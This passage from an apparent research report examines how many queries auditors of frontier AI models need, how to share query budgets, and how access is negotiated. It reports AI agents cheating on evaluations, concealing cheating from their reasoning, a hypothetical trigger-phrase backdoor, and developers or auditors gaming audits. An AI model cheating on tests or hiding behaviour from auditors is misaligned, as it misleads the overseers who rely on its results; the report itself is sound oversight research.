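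The rule also covers only one kind of failure, named in advance. To rule out 100 kinds at once, each at a rate of one in 10,000, the auditor can divide the 5% chance of error by 100. This raises the requirement from 30,000 trials to about 76,000, provided the same trials could reveal any of the failures. For failures nobody has thought of, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bases a limit on the number of failure types seen exactly once. If six types have each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, a standard estimate of the chance that the next session shows a new type is 6/3,000, or 0.2%.

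A long record without failures can still mislead if an attacker can save his progress. Suppose an attack has three steps and the model helps with each one time in 100. The attacker needs about a million tries if every refusal sends him back to the beginning, but only about 300 if he can keep each step he completes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) therefore argues that a clean record puts an upper limit on the risk of a whole campaign only if the auditor also models what an attacker loses when an attempt fails.

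### Comparing two models

Many audits ask which of two models behaves better, which can take far fewer trials. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives Gray Swan's figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as 4.1%. If those are the true rates, the number of independent runs an auditor needs for each model is

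n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
= 7.85 × 0.0473 / 0.00109 ≈ 340.

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, a small gap requires many runs. Telling GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs, would take about 16,400 runs of each model.

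*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proves a similar result for catching a service that secretly passes some requests to a different model. Catching a service that diverts 1% of requests takes ten times as many queries as catching one that diverts 10% if the other model's answers stand out clearly, and a hundred times as many if they barely stand out.

Gray Swan probably used fewer than 340 runs per model. Faisal describes 25 scenarios with five repeats of each variant, or 125 runs if each scenario has one variant. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one model's results on the benchmark, lists five runs for most scenarios and 44 for one. With 125 independent runs per model, an auditor would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%. Since the published rate is an average over 25 scenarios, a single cheat in one five-run scenario would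 be enough to produce 0.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The results for single scenarios are much less certain. Beam never left its permitted scope in five runs of one hacking exercise, but that result is compatible with a true violation rate as high as 45%.

All these figures count runs, and one run by an agent may contain hundreds of calls to the model. At 300 calls per run, the 680 runs for comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 would use 204,000 calls. A cap of 100,000 would allow the comparison only if it counted runs rather than calls. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure in runs of that length would take 900 million calls, about six times the traffic described in Anthropic's September report on Alibaba.

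### How much testing evaluators report

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports how often five models tried to cheat in the institute's cybersecurity tests, but the text does not give the number of runs. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the number for one of them, GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 tasks with three different prompts, or 69 runs per model. Gray Swan's public contest in November drew 5.7 million messages from people trying to break 26 models.

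| Test | Trials per model | Lowest failure rate that a clean record could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Kouremetis | 69 | 4.2% |
| Gray Swan, cheating benchmark | about 125 | 2.4% |
| AISI, for GPT-5.4 | 475 | 0.6% |
| Largest prompt set in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* | 2,100 | 0.14% |
| Gray Swan, November contest | about 220,000 on average | 0.0014%, or 1 in 73,000 |

The last column assumes the trials are independent, which favors the contest, where one person may send many similar messages. All the tests except the contest would fit easily under a cap of a few thousand runs per model, but they are too small to rule out the rare failures that matter most in a model with very many users.

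Distinguishing GPT-5.4's 14.1% from Claude Mythos Preview's 7.8% takes about 380 independent runs of each model, so the institute could probably do it if it ran each about 475 times. It would need about 8,000 runs of each to distinguish GPT-5.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.6%.

How carefully evaluators read transcripts can matter as much as how many they collect. Kouremetis reports that with the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the successful runs in Dreadnode's audit involved cheating. NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Some of the gap arises because NIST counted all logs, including failed runs, but Dreadnode also audited each of its 1,518 transcripts individually. An auditor who discards runs because the model cheated needs more queries to replace them. AISI says that cheating significantly affected the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent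 testing organisation.

### Forecasting from a small sample

An auditor can sometimes estimate how often a rare failure occurs without waiting to see one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, most of them at Anthropic) measured how often a given prompt would produce a dangerous answer if sent repeatedly. The chance is tiny for most prompts, but a few account for most of the risk, and a larger sample of prompts is likely to include worse ones.

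"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" found that the worst prompts become more dangerous at a predictable rate as the number of prompts grows. Each prompt has some chance of producing a dangerous answer. Let Q(n) be the chance that only one prompt in n exceeds. Plotted against ln n, the quantity −ln(−ln Q(n)) tends towards a straight line. If Q is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks the size of the exponent by the same proportion. Suppose that for a hypothetical model Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. Two more tenfold increases shrink it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce a dangerous answer about one time in 60. An auditor could make this forecast after testing only 1,000 prompts, and might not have seen a single dangerous answer.

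Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, fitting the line to the ten highest values in each sample. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low, the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample was too low 72% of the time.

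The forecast assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, but real attackers change their prompts when they fail. The tests also covered forecasts only up to about a thousand times the sample size, and forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating to a million times.

Most of these experiments used the model's own probabilities for each token, which give the chance of a particular answer without the model having to generate it. Providers have reason to withhold these probabilities, because researchers have used them to help recover the last layer of OpenAI's models. When the team used only text, it sampled each prompt at least 100 times, and up to 500 times for some substances, so 1,000 prompts would require at least 100,000 answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate the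 chance for each prompt, but it uses the model's activations, internal signals that only someone with inside access can read.

### Choosing the most informative questions

Auditors who already know what they want to measure can save queries by choosing them well. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a hate-speech detector works less well on comments about some groups of people than others. The audit started with about 50,000 comments that people had already labelled. A program trains two small stand-in models that both match the detector's answers so far, one with the largest possible difference between groups and the other with the smallest. It then queries the comments on which the two models disagree most, and stops when their estimates of the difference are close.

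The program measured the difference to within 0.02 after 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for a sample balanced across groups. But the team had deliberately made that model very biased. With GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model asked to judge people's occupations from their biographies, the program needed about a fifth as many queries, 340 instead of 1,748. At a looser accuracy of 0.05, the reduction was smaller, from 212 to 148. The method needs correct labels, information on which group each text concerns, and numerical scores from the model. It also measures an average difference, so it would not find a rare failure that nobody had labelled.

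*Uncovering the Tells* (2026) uses a similar idea to check whether a model has trained on a test's questions. Only some words in a text carry evidence of this. If one word in 20 does, testing only those words takes about a twentieth as many queries as testing words at random, but the auditor first has to guess which words they are.

A proof that some inputs are safe can also reduce the number of queries needed. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026), researchers proved that part of a small system's inputs could not produce the error in question. Sampling only the rest took 82% to 97% fewer queries for the same accuracy. By the zero-failure rule, a proof covering 90% of inputs would cut 3 million trials to 300,000. An auditor who can only send queries would need someone else to supply the proof.

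### What auditors lose with noisy totals

A developer could also give auditors statistics with noise added, as the Census Bureau did, and withhold the individual records. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested this on two ordinary prediction models. One predicted whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and the other whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. A simulated auditor checked whether the models treated racial groups differently.

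In one version, the auditor received only a count of right and wrong predictions for each group, with Laplace noise added. The results were reliable at an epsilon of 0.05 if the data covered more than 5,000 people. With 1,000 people, the auditor needed an epsilon of about 0.5, because the same noise distorts smaller counts more. Two groups with four possible outcomes each give eight counts, which average 625 people in a sample of 5,000. At an epsilon of 0.05, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 28, or about 5% of that average. In a sample of 1,000, it would be 23%.

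Both values of epsilon are far below the redistricting file's 19.61 because the auditor asked for eight numbers, while the Bureau published billions. Totals like the auditor's can be enough for a legal case. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used similar counts, without noise, as evidence of indirect discrimination when it assessed a fraud-detection system at the tax administration.

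With totals alone, though, an auditor can't find out why a difference exists or examine a group that nobody thought to count. *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) therefore recommends publishing totals as a minimum and letting auditors analyse individual records in a secure environment. Artificial records that imitate the real ones were a poor substitute because they tended to hide differences between groups.

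### What queries alone can't reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that some audits would fail even with unlimited queries. An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers can use four of the 14 evaluation techniques it lists. The other ten need token probabilities, access to the model's internals, permission to train the model further, or documents and data from the developer.

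The main argument for giving auditors a model's weights is that the model has too many possible inputs to test by sampling. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret sequence of four words, from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10¹⁶ such sequences, so 3 million random prompts would almost certainly miss it. An auditor with the weights can search more efficiently by calculating which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to misbehaving. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether a dangerous ability returns. Auditors with this access can also test the model separately from the filters around it, which an ordinary user can't do.

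Later evidence supports part of this. AISI found that models often did not admit to cheating when asked, so it also examined their step-by-step reasoning. It had to leave out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning. But the other models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, so greater access did not solve the problem.

People do, however, find many failures with queries alone. Participants in Gray Swan's November contest broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times by sending messages. Kouremetis also found cheating by reading what agents did, without studying their weights. Queries are good at showing that a failure exists, but an auditor who has to confirm a developer's claim of safety needs evidence that none exists, and queries provide much weaker evidence of that.

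In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to diagnose and repair small medical networks from their weights alone, with every tool disabled. Nobody appears to have audited a frontier model that way. Such an audit would use no queries, but the auditor would need to see the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a compromise in which auditors can run any analysis on the developer's system but can't copy the model. A cap that counted only prompts and answers would not measure how much an auditor learned through such access.

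## Rules for sharing one budget among rival users

An allocator must set the size of the budget and divide it among users who each want more. Economists and computer scientists have studied both decisions for statistical data, and a few agencies have tried systems in which outsiders draw on a limited budget.

### Setting the total

Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, treat privacy and accuracy as public goods, because everyone in the data gets the same epsilon and anyone can read the tables. The agency should therefore count everybody's gains and losses. Each increase in epsilon buys less accuracy than the one before, so the best total is the point where

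accuracy gained per extra unit of epsilon = k / b.

Here k is the average person's loss from one more unit of epsilon, and b is the average person's gain from one more unit of accuracy. Below that point, extra accuracy is worth the loss of privacy.

Their example is a federal programme that pays school districts according to how many disadvantaged pupils they have. Suppose the Census Bureau publishes a noisy count for each of 13,000 districts. With Laplace noise, the squared errors add up to 2 × 13,000/ε², so a small increase in epsilon reduces them at a rate of 4 × 13,000/ε³. For the cost of privacy loss, they used $1,400 per child, roughly what identity theft costs a victim, and there are 46 million school-age children. For the cost of errors, they used the square of the funding per pupil, which averages about 20 million. If privacy and accuracy get equal weight, the condition becomes

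4 × 13,000/ε³ = 1,400 × 46 million / 20 million,

which gives an epsilon of about 2.5. A typical district's grant would then be wrong by about $2,500, or 70 cents per pupil. At an epsilon of 0.1, closer to what privacy advocates usually recommend, it would be wrong by about $63,000, or $18 per pupil.

The best epsilon is not very sensitive to the value placed on privacy, because epsilon is cubed in the formula. If privacy were worth ten times as much, the best epsilon would fall only to about 1.2. But the $1,400 is a stand-in, and Abowd and Schmutte found very little research on how people value public statistics. The committee that set the 2020 census budget had neither average and worked from accuracy targets.

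To apply the same condition to an AI model, an allocator would need to know what an auditor would learn from another million queries and how much harm those queries would do. The auditor can calculate part of the gain, because when no trial fails, the lowest failure rate that the results rule out is inversely proportional to the number of trials. Nobody has measured the harm. The developer bears much of the loss from copying, while the public gets much of the benefit from an audit, so a developer that weighed only its own losses and benefits would allow auditors too few queries in total.

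Abowd and Schmutte also show that it matters when an agency adds privacy protection. The Bureau of Economic Analysis builds the national accounts partly from Census Bureau tables that are already protected. Using the confidential figures and protecting only the finished accounts would improve both accuracy and privacy. An audit could likewise give the auditor full access and restrict only the published report.

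### When users choose their own questions

The school example assumes the agency knows in advance which tables it will publish. For users with their own questions, Abowd and Schmutte suggested that the US tax authority, the IRS, could run tax simulations on confidential returns and release noisy results. Each user would have a separate privacy-loss limit, and the IRS would track the total.

The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, has been building something similar with the IRS. Tyagi (2024), in *Communicating Quality While Building a Privacy-Preserving Validation Server*, says the aim is to let more researchers use tax data without weakening privacy. *Protecting Privacy and Expanding Access in a Modern Administrative Tax Data System* describes the system's two parts, which are a synthetic file that has the same general patterns as real tax returns but contains no actual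 returns, and a validation server that runs researchers' programs on the real data.

A researcher submits a program to the server and gets initial results with noise added. Tyagi explains that the researcher can then draw on a "review and refine" budget for more accurate results, and on a separate budget to release results to the public. Burman (2024) says that the first budget would be larger, and that users would apply to an agency for their allocation. The IRS expects the automatic noise to save staff work, because employees had to review results by hand in an older Census Bureau system.

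Testers of the first prototype, built in 2020 and 2021, wanted to run more kinds of analysis, particularly regressions, and to write their programs in a familiar language such as R. The Urban Institute built a second version between 2022 and 2024. Burman lists two problems that remained: how to calculate the privacy cost of more complex analyses, and how to show useful error messages without wasting budget. If a program fails because no taxpayer meets some condition, a message that says so reveals an exact fact about confidential data. The Institute still calls the second version a prototype and lists open problems with its security, privacy and ease of use.

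Snoke's *The Secure Query System* describes a narrower service that the IRS is developing with two university teams. It links a client's own data to tax records and returns only protected earnings totals. Such a narrow service should make the privacy loss from each request easier to calculate, but it would be a poor model for an auditor looking for unexpected failures.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics takes another approach in TableBuilder, an online tool for making tables from census data. It uses the cell-key method described earlier, so repeating a question doesn't help remove the noise, but users can often get the same number in different ways. Someone who wants a town's exact population can request the numbers of men and women, then of renters and owners, and so on, and add up each pair, which gives totals with different noise. If the noise on each count were independent and had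 a standard deviation of 2, the average of 100 such totals would have a standard deviation of only about 0.3, so rounding it would usually give the true figure.

An AI developer could apply the idea by always giving the same answer to the same prompt. Someone trying to copy the model could get around this by rewording the prompt, but an auditor could no longer measure how often the model fails on a given prompt.

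Unplanned queries use more of the budget because the allocator has to guess what will come next. *LAPRAS* (Mundra, Sealfon and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that for some sets of queries, any system that must answer them one at a time has exponentially larger errors than one that sees the whole set first. The paper's own system predicts which queries will come, answers those together in advance, and keeps the rest of the budget for unexpected ones. If there are more unexpected queries than it estimated, it draws on a reserve, using half of what is left for each, and stops when too little remains.

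When nearly all the predictions were right, the typical error on one of the two datasets fell from 193 to 14. When almost none were right, the error was 202, slightly worse than the 187 for a system that made no predictions. Business databases suit this method because many of their queries come from the same scheduled jobs. An auditor's standard tests are also predictable, but follow-up questions to a suspicious answer are not.

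### Shares that leave nobody worse off

*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) calls a single budget for everyone the safest arrangement. But each group needs a minimum share to get usable results, so with many groups, the minimum shares would quickly add up to more than any reasonable total.

A custodian can sometimes serve more analysts from the same privacy-loss budget. Zhang and He show that colluding analysts' combined loss can be as low as the largest single share if the custodian produces one good answer and adds further noise to it for analysts with smaller shares. The noisier copies give the group no new information. Similarly, three auditors who study the same million answers from a model expose no more of it than one auditor would.

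Analysts usually want different things, however, and an allocator that minimises the overall error can sacrifice some of them. Pujol, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Budget Sharing for Multi-Analyst Differential Privacy*, propose three conditions for a fair rule:

- Sharing incentive: nobody gets less accurate results than they would from their own share alone.
- Non-interference: when another analyst joins and brings a share, nobody already there gets worse results.
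- Adaptivity: the rule takes account of what people actually ask.

In one example, Alice, Bob and Carol are studying deaths from COVID-19 in 11 age groups, and each is entitled to a third of a privacy-loss budget of epsilon = 1. Alice and Bob want the count for each age group, and Carol wants only the total. The allocator could give them separate budgets, or pool their shares and publish the 11 counts. Carol would then have to add up the counts herself, and her total would include the noise from all 11.

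Pujol and colleagues designed a third rule, called waterfilling. Each analyst assigns their share of the budget to the questions they want answered. If several analysts want the same question answered, the system combines their shares and answers it once. Every analyst can use all the answers. The table applies the three rules to the example.

| Rule | Noise on each age group (Alice and Bob), standard deviation | Noise on the total (Carol), standard deviation |
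|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Pooled, 11 counts published | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Waterfilling | 2.0 | 3.6 |

Pooling helps Alice and Bob a great deal but makes Carol worse off than she would have been alone. Waterfilling helps all three, although Alice and Bob get less accuracy than they would from pooling.

Pooling can also break the second condition. Suppose two analysts who both want the total share two-thirds of the budget, and the noise on the total has a standard deviation of 2.1. A third analyst then joins and asks for all 11 counts. The overall error is lowest if the allocator publishes only those counts, but this raises the standard deviation of the noise on the total to 4.7. An allocator could avoid such conflicts by always publishing the same detailed table, but that would fail the third condition, because someone who wanted a single total from a table of 100 ages would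 get ten times the noise.

Pujol and colleagues proved that waterfilling meets all three conditions when the questions are counts and the system merges only identical ones. They also proved that waterfilling never does worse than separate budgets.

### Why the order of requests matters

Waterfilling requires everyone to submit their questions before the system answers any. *Multi-Analyst Differential Privacy for Online Query Answering* (Pujol, Sun and colleagues, 2022) covers the case where questions arrive one at a time and early ones can use up other people's shares of the budget.

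Suppose Alice and Bob are each entitled to half the budget, and Alice asks more questions than her half covers. If Bob will ask the same questions, the allocator can safely use the whole budget on Alice, since Bob can reuse her answers. If he will ask about different people, he will need his half. The allocator has to decide before Bob asks his questions, so a rule that always protects him must refuse some of Alice's requests, even when the refusals later prove unnecessary.

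The disadvantage of sharing the budget grows with the number of analysts. In the worst case with eight equal analysts, the first can get answers to only about a quarter as many questions, at the same accuracy, as the whole budget would allow.

Pujol and colleagues offer two remedies. In the first, each analyst gives up part of their share of the budget at the start to produce a basic set of answers. The system stores every answer it gives and repeats it to anyone who asks the same question, without using more of the budget. Analysts who have used up their shares can combine stored answers into estimates. In the second, analysts take turns, which prevents one from using the whole budget before another arrives but may leave the first waiting for the second to think of a question.

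Taking turns could work for a few known auditors but would be impractical for millions of customers. If each account got a turn, the rule would also favour anyone with many accounts. For example, the operators who ran thousands of fraudulent Claude accounts would have had thousands of turns.

### Credit for answers already released

*Residual Privacy Budgeting with Weighted Scarcity Allocation for Online Query Answering* (Khoshmehr and Beltran, 2026) goes further in reusing answers. Suppose one analyst has used 0.7 units of the budget on an answer, and another asks the same question but needs the accuracy that 1.0 units would give. The system deducts only another 0.3 units, produces a second noisy answer and combines it with the first.

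They prove that if the budget can meet every request, this rule uses no more of it than a planner who knew all the questions in advance. They say that Pujol's approach doesn't credit earlier answers, although its store does return them without using more budget. They add the option to use budget only for accuracy beyond that of an earlier answer.

The rule works only for exact repeats, and the proof assumes that nobody chooses a question in response to an earlier answer. The rule also doesn't help when the budget is too small for every request. Suppose the first request would use the entire budget. If the allocator refuses it and no other request comes, the budget goes unused. If the allocator accepts it and 100 small requests follow, it has satisfied one user instead of 100. Khoshmehr and Beltran prove that no fixed rule can guarantee a good result in both cases.

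Reusing answers can also reveal what other people are asking. If an auditor's first request for an answer uses none of the budget, someone else must already have asked. *Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation* (Hsu, Roth and Ullman, 2012) presents a system in which each answer depends very little on other analysts' questions. It protects an analyst even if the others collude or open several accounts. Auditors with hidden tests might want that protection from one another, but it would be hard to combine with a public list of past answers.

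### Pooling auditors' results

Auditors of an AI model can save queries by combining their results. Suppose three auditors run a million queries each and none sees a failure. By the zero-failure rule, each can rule out failure rates above about 3 in a million. Their combined three million queries rule out rates above about 1 in a million. To reach that figure separately, each auditor would need three million queries, or nine million in total.

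For this to work, the three sets of transcripts must be comparable. The auditors have to test the same version of the model, with the same safeguards, and agree on what counts as a failure. If they all use the same prompts, or if one tests chemistry and another tests hacking, the three million trials can't simply go into the formula as one sample.

The saving doesn't depend on how the allocator divides the queries. Thirty auditors with 100,000 queries each could reach the same result if they shared their findings. Requiring them to share could therefore help the audit more than increasing the total number of queries.

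But three million transcripts in one place would be worth stealing, because a competitor could train a model on them. Auditors could reduce that risk by sharing only how many trials they ran and how many failed, but then they couldn't check one another's work.

### Auditors who invent results

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when some auditors in a shared audit secretly work for the developer. Each auditor asks the model questions from a private set and reports only four counts: the number of questions about each of two groups, and the number of positive decisions for each group. The audit then compares the two groups' rates of positive decisions.

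The auditors have to add up their counts before calculating rates, because an auditor with few questions about one group can get a very inaccurate estimate. In a test on online comments, where estimates could range from −1 to 1, the middle 90% of 20 auditors' own estimates spanned 0.14 when their questions were similar and 1.81 when their questions were very different. Adding the counts gives the same result as one auditor asking all the questions.

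Adding counts also makes it easy to cheat. In the same test, the model labelled comments about Christians as toxic about 23 percentage points less often than comments about Muslims. Two dishonest auditors alongside 20 honest ones were enough to make the model look fair, and three reversed the apparent difference. Each dishonest auditor reported a large batch of non-toxic comments about one group, no bigger than the largest honest batch, and didn't need to query the model to do so.

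Biswas and colleagues then limited how much each auditor could report per round. One dishonest auditor still made the model look fair after about 80% of the rounds, two did so after about 25%, and three after about 10%.

Biswas and colleagues guard against cheating by comparing each auditor's reports with that auditor's own past reports. Discarding all unusual reports would also exclude honest auditors who serve unusual populations. An honest auditor draws from the same set of questions throughout, so their reported rates stay fairly steady, while the simulated cheat has to keep adjusting its numbers to cancel out what the others find. A report three standard deviations from an auditor's own history gets one-sixteenth of the normal weight.

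This reduced the error by up to 78% on average compared with no defence. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no moderately or very unfair model passed as fair. Slightly unfair models were harder to catch. In the simulation, cheats didn't coordinate and nobody could join under several names. A cheat who chose one plausible false rate at the start and kept to it would look consistent and could escape this check.

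An allocator could help, because its records would show whether an auditor had sent the queries. To detect an auditor who sent them but lied about the answers, it would also need the answers.

One false report does less damage in a search for rare failures, as long as auditors can't exaggerate how many trials they ran. If one of the three auditors in the earlier example had falsely reported a million trials without a failure, the other two auditors' two million real trials would still rule out failure rates above 1.5 in a million.

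### A developer who knows where auditors will look

The developer may also change its behaviour once it knows how the allocator has divided the budget. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this as a game and examines how the division should change if the organisation under study reacts to it. The paper names the 2020 census system as an analogue, but the Bureau did not have this problem, because a county can't change its population in response to the noise.

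The game has three steps:

1. The auditor chooses several harms to measure, such as the rates at which a screening system wrongly rejects people from different groups. The auditor announces how much of a fixed epsilon each statistic will get, and how much of the staff's time will go into following it up.
2. The developer sees this and decides how much effort to spend on reducing each harm.
3. A regulator or trusted service publishes the noisy statistics, and the auditor investigates.

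Each harm gets an observability score between 0 and 1, which is its share of the follow-up time multiplied by how informative its noisy statistic is. The developer tries to minimise the cost of its effort plus each remaining harm multiplied by its score. A harm with a low score costs the developer little, so it gets little effort. The auditor tries to minimise what Burnat and Davidson call the observability gap:

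gap = sum over all harms of (importance × (1 − observability) × remaining harm).

The worked example has three harms, which all start at 1, but the first is three times as important as each of the others. The total budget is ε = 3, and a statistic that receives a share ε of it has an informativeness of 1 − e^(−ε). The example compares an equal division of the budget with one that favours the first harm, though the second isn't presented as the best possible division.

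| | Equal division | Division favouring the first harm |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up time | one-third each | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Epsilon | 1, 1, 1 | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Developer's effort | 0.177 each | 0.375, 0.049, 0.049 |
| Remaining harm | 0.838 each | 0.687, 0.952, 0.952 |
| Remaining harm, weighted by importance | 4.191 | 3.966 |
| Observability gap | 3.308 | 2.742 |

The gap falls by 17%, but the weighted harm falls by only 5%. Without the weights, total harm rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59, because the developer neglects the two harms that the auditor watches less. Most of the fall in the gap comes from the auditor paying more attention to the important harm, since the gap would still have fallen to about 2.73 if the developer had kept its effort at 0.177 for each harm. The example shows that the developer shifts its effort toward the harm the auditor watches most, but it gives the auditor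 little reason to fear that shift.

In other cases, the shift does matter. Burnat and Davidson prove that when two harms are equal, observing them unevenly makes the gap larger than it would be if the developer divided its effort equally. The proof applies when the developer spends all its available effort and the less visible harm has at least as much weight in the gap as the more visible one. In general, the developer's reaction can make the gap larger or smaller.

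They also show that dividing the budget in proportion to the size of each harm isn't always best. Suppose two harms are equally large, but as epsilon rises, the statistic for one becomes informative twice as fast as the statistic for the other. With an epsilon of 1 each, the faster one is 86% informative and the slower one 63%. Moving a little of the budget to the slower one reduces the gap.

A program called SPAD searches for better divisions by repeatedly adjusting the auditor's choices and recalculating the developer's response. In simulations with a total epsilon of at least 0.5, it reduced the gap by 5% to 14% compared with an equal division when all harms were equally important, and by 20% to 44% when they were not. It also did 13% to 20% better than dividing the budget in proportion to importance. At the smallest budget, an epsilon of 0.1, the methods performed about the same.

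Burnat and Davidson attribute that 13% to 20% advantage to anticipating the developer's response. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because SPAD also accounts for how quickly each statistic becomes informative and the proportional rule doesn't. A fairer test would compare SPAD with a program that used the same information but treated the developer's effort as fixed.

The simulations use invented harms and costs, and they assume a developer that knows the auditor's plan and responds perfectly. Nobody has tested whether real developers behave this way. The game has only one round, and the developer can't interfere with the published statistics. The observability score also simplifies detection by treating the chance of detecting a harm as independent of how much of the harm remains, and the score isn't itself a probability of detection.

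Most importantly for a cap on queries, the epsilon in this game protects the people whose records the auditor uses. It does not protect the model's weights or stop anyone from copying its abilities, and the game takes the total epsilon as given. The developer's incentive would be similar under a query cap, though. If an allocator announced 900,000 queries for testing biological risks and 10,000 for testing deception, a developer that cared mainly about passing would know it could neglect deception. The allocator could keep the division secret, but a developer that stores the auditors' prompts could work out much of it from them.

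## How auditors' access is decided today and who could allocate it

Nobody currently divides a total number of queries among a frontier model's auditors. Brundage and colleagues describe how each auditor negotiates with each developer, usually through a custom contract that the public rarely sees. The developer can influence when the audit happens, what it covers and what the auditor may publish. Governments have become more involved this year, but mainly in choosing who gets access to a model.

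### One contract at a time

According to METR (2026), OpenAI let METR's testers query three versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in June: the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently without the usual safeguards) and a version that showed the model's raw step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company.

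In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and says the review didn't change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

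METR does not report how long it tested the model or how many queries it sent, and more queries might not have settled its main result. That result was an estimate of how long a task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The estimate depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. It was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

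Auditors often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). A deadline and a rate limit together already cap the number of queries. An auditor who may send 60 prompts a minute for five days can send at most 432,000. If none of them produces a failure, that is enough to rule out a failure rate of about one in 144,000.

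Researchers without a contract have to use the commercial version of a model. Charnock and colleagues point out that its safeguards can hide the model's capabilities and that its rate limits may prevent statistically significant results. OpenAI offers security researchers an intermediate option, Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets applicants before giving them access to more permissive models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that the program doesn't cover other kinds of testing.

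Government institutes have separate agreements with developers. AISI tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI's testers can use unreleased models with reduced safeguards and work in classified settings, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*.

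### How far the US government controls access

An executive order in June let officials help choose who gets early access to some AI models. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, the order applies to models whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold in a classified test. Under the officially voluntary scheme, developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" get it, and may work with officials to select those partners.

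Two cases that month suggest that developers find it hard to refuse the government. Ten days after the order, and three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the government issued a directive restricting the model, partly because of a disputed security flaw (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). The Brennan Center (2026) calls the result a chaotic ban on foreigners using it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the administration then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the first such request before a release.

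OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) confirms that the company began with a small group at the government's request and told officials who was in it. The company also said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

In July CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the Trump administration was now dictating who could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided through their cybersecurity programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

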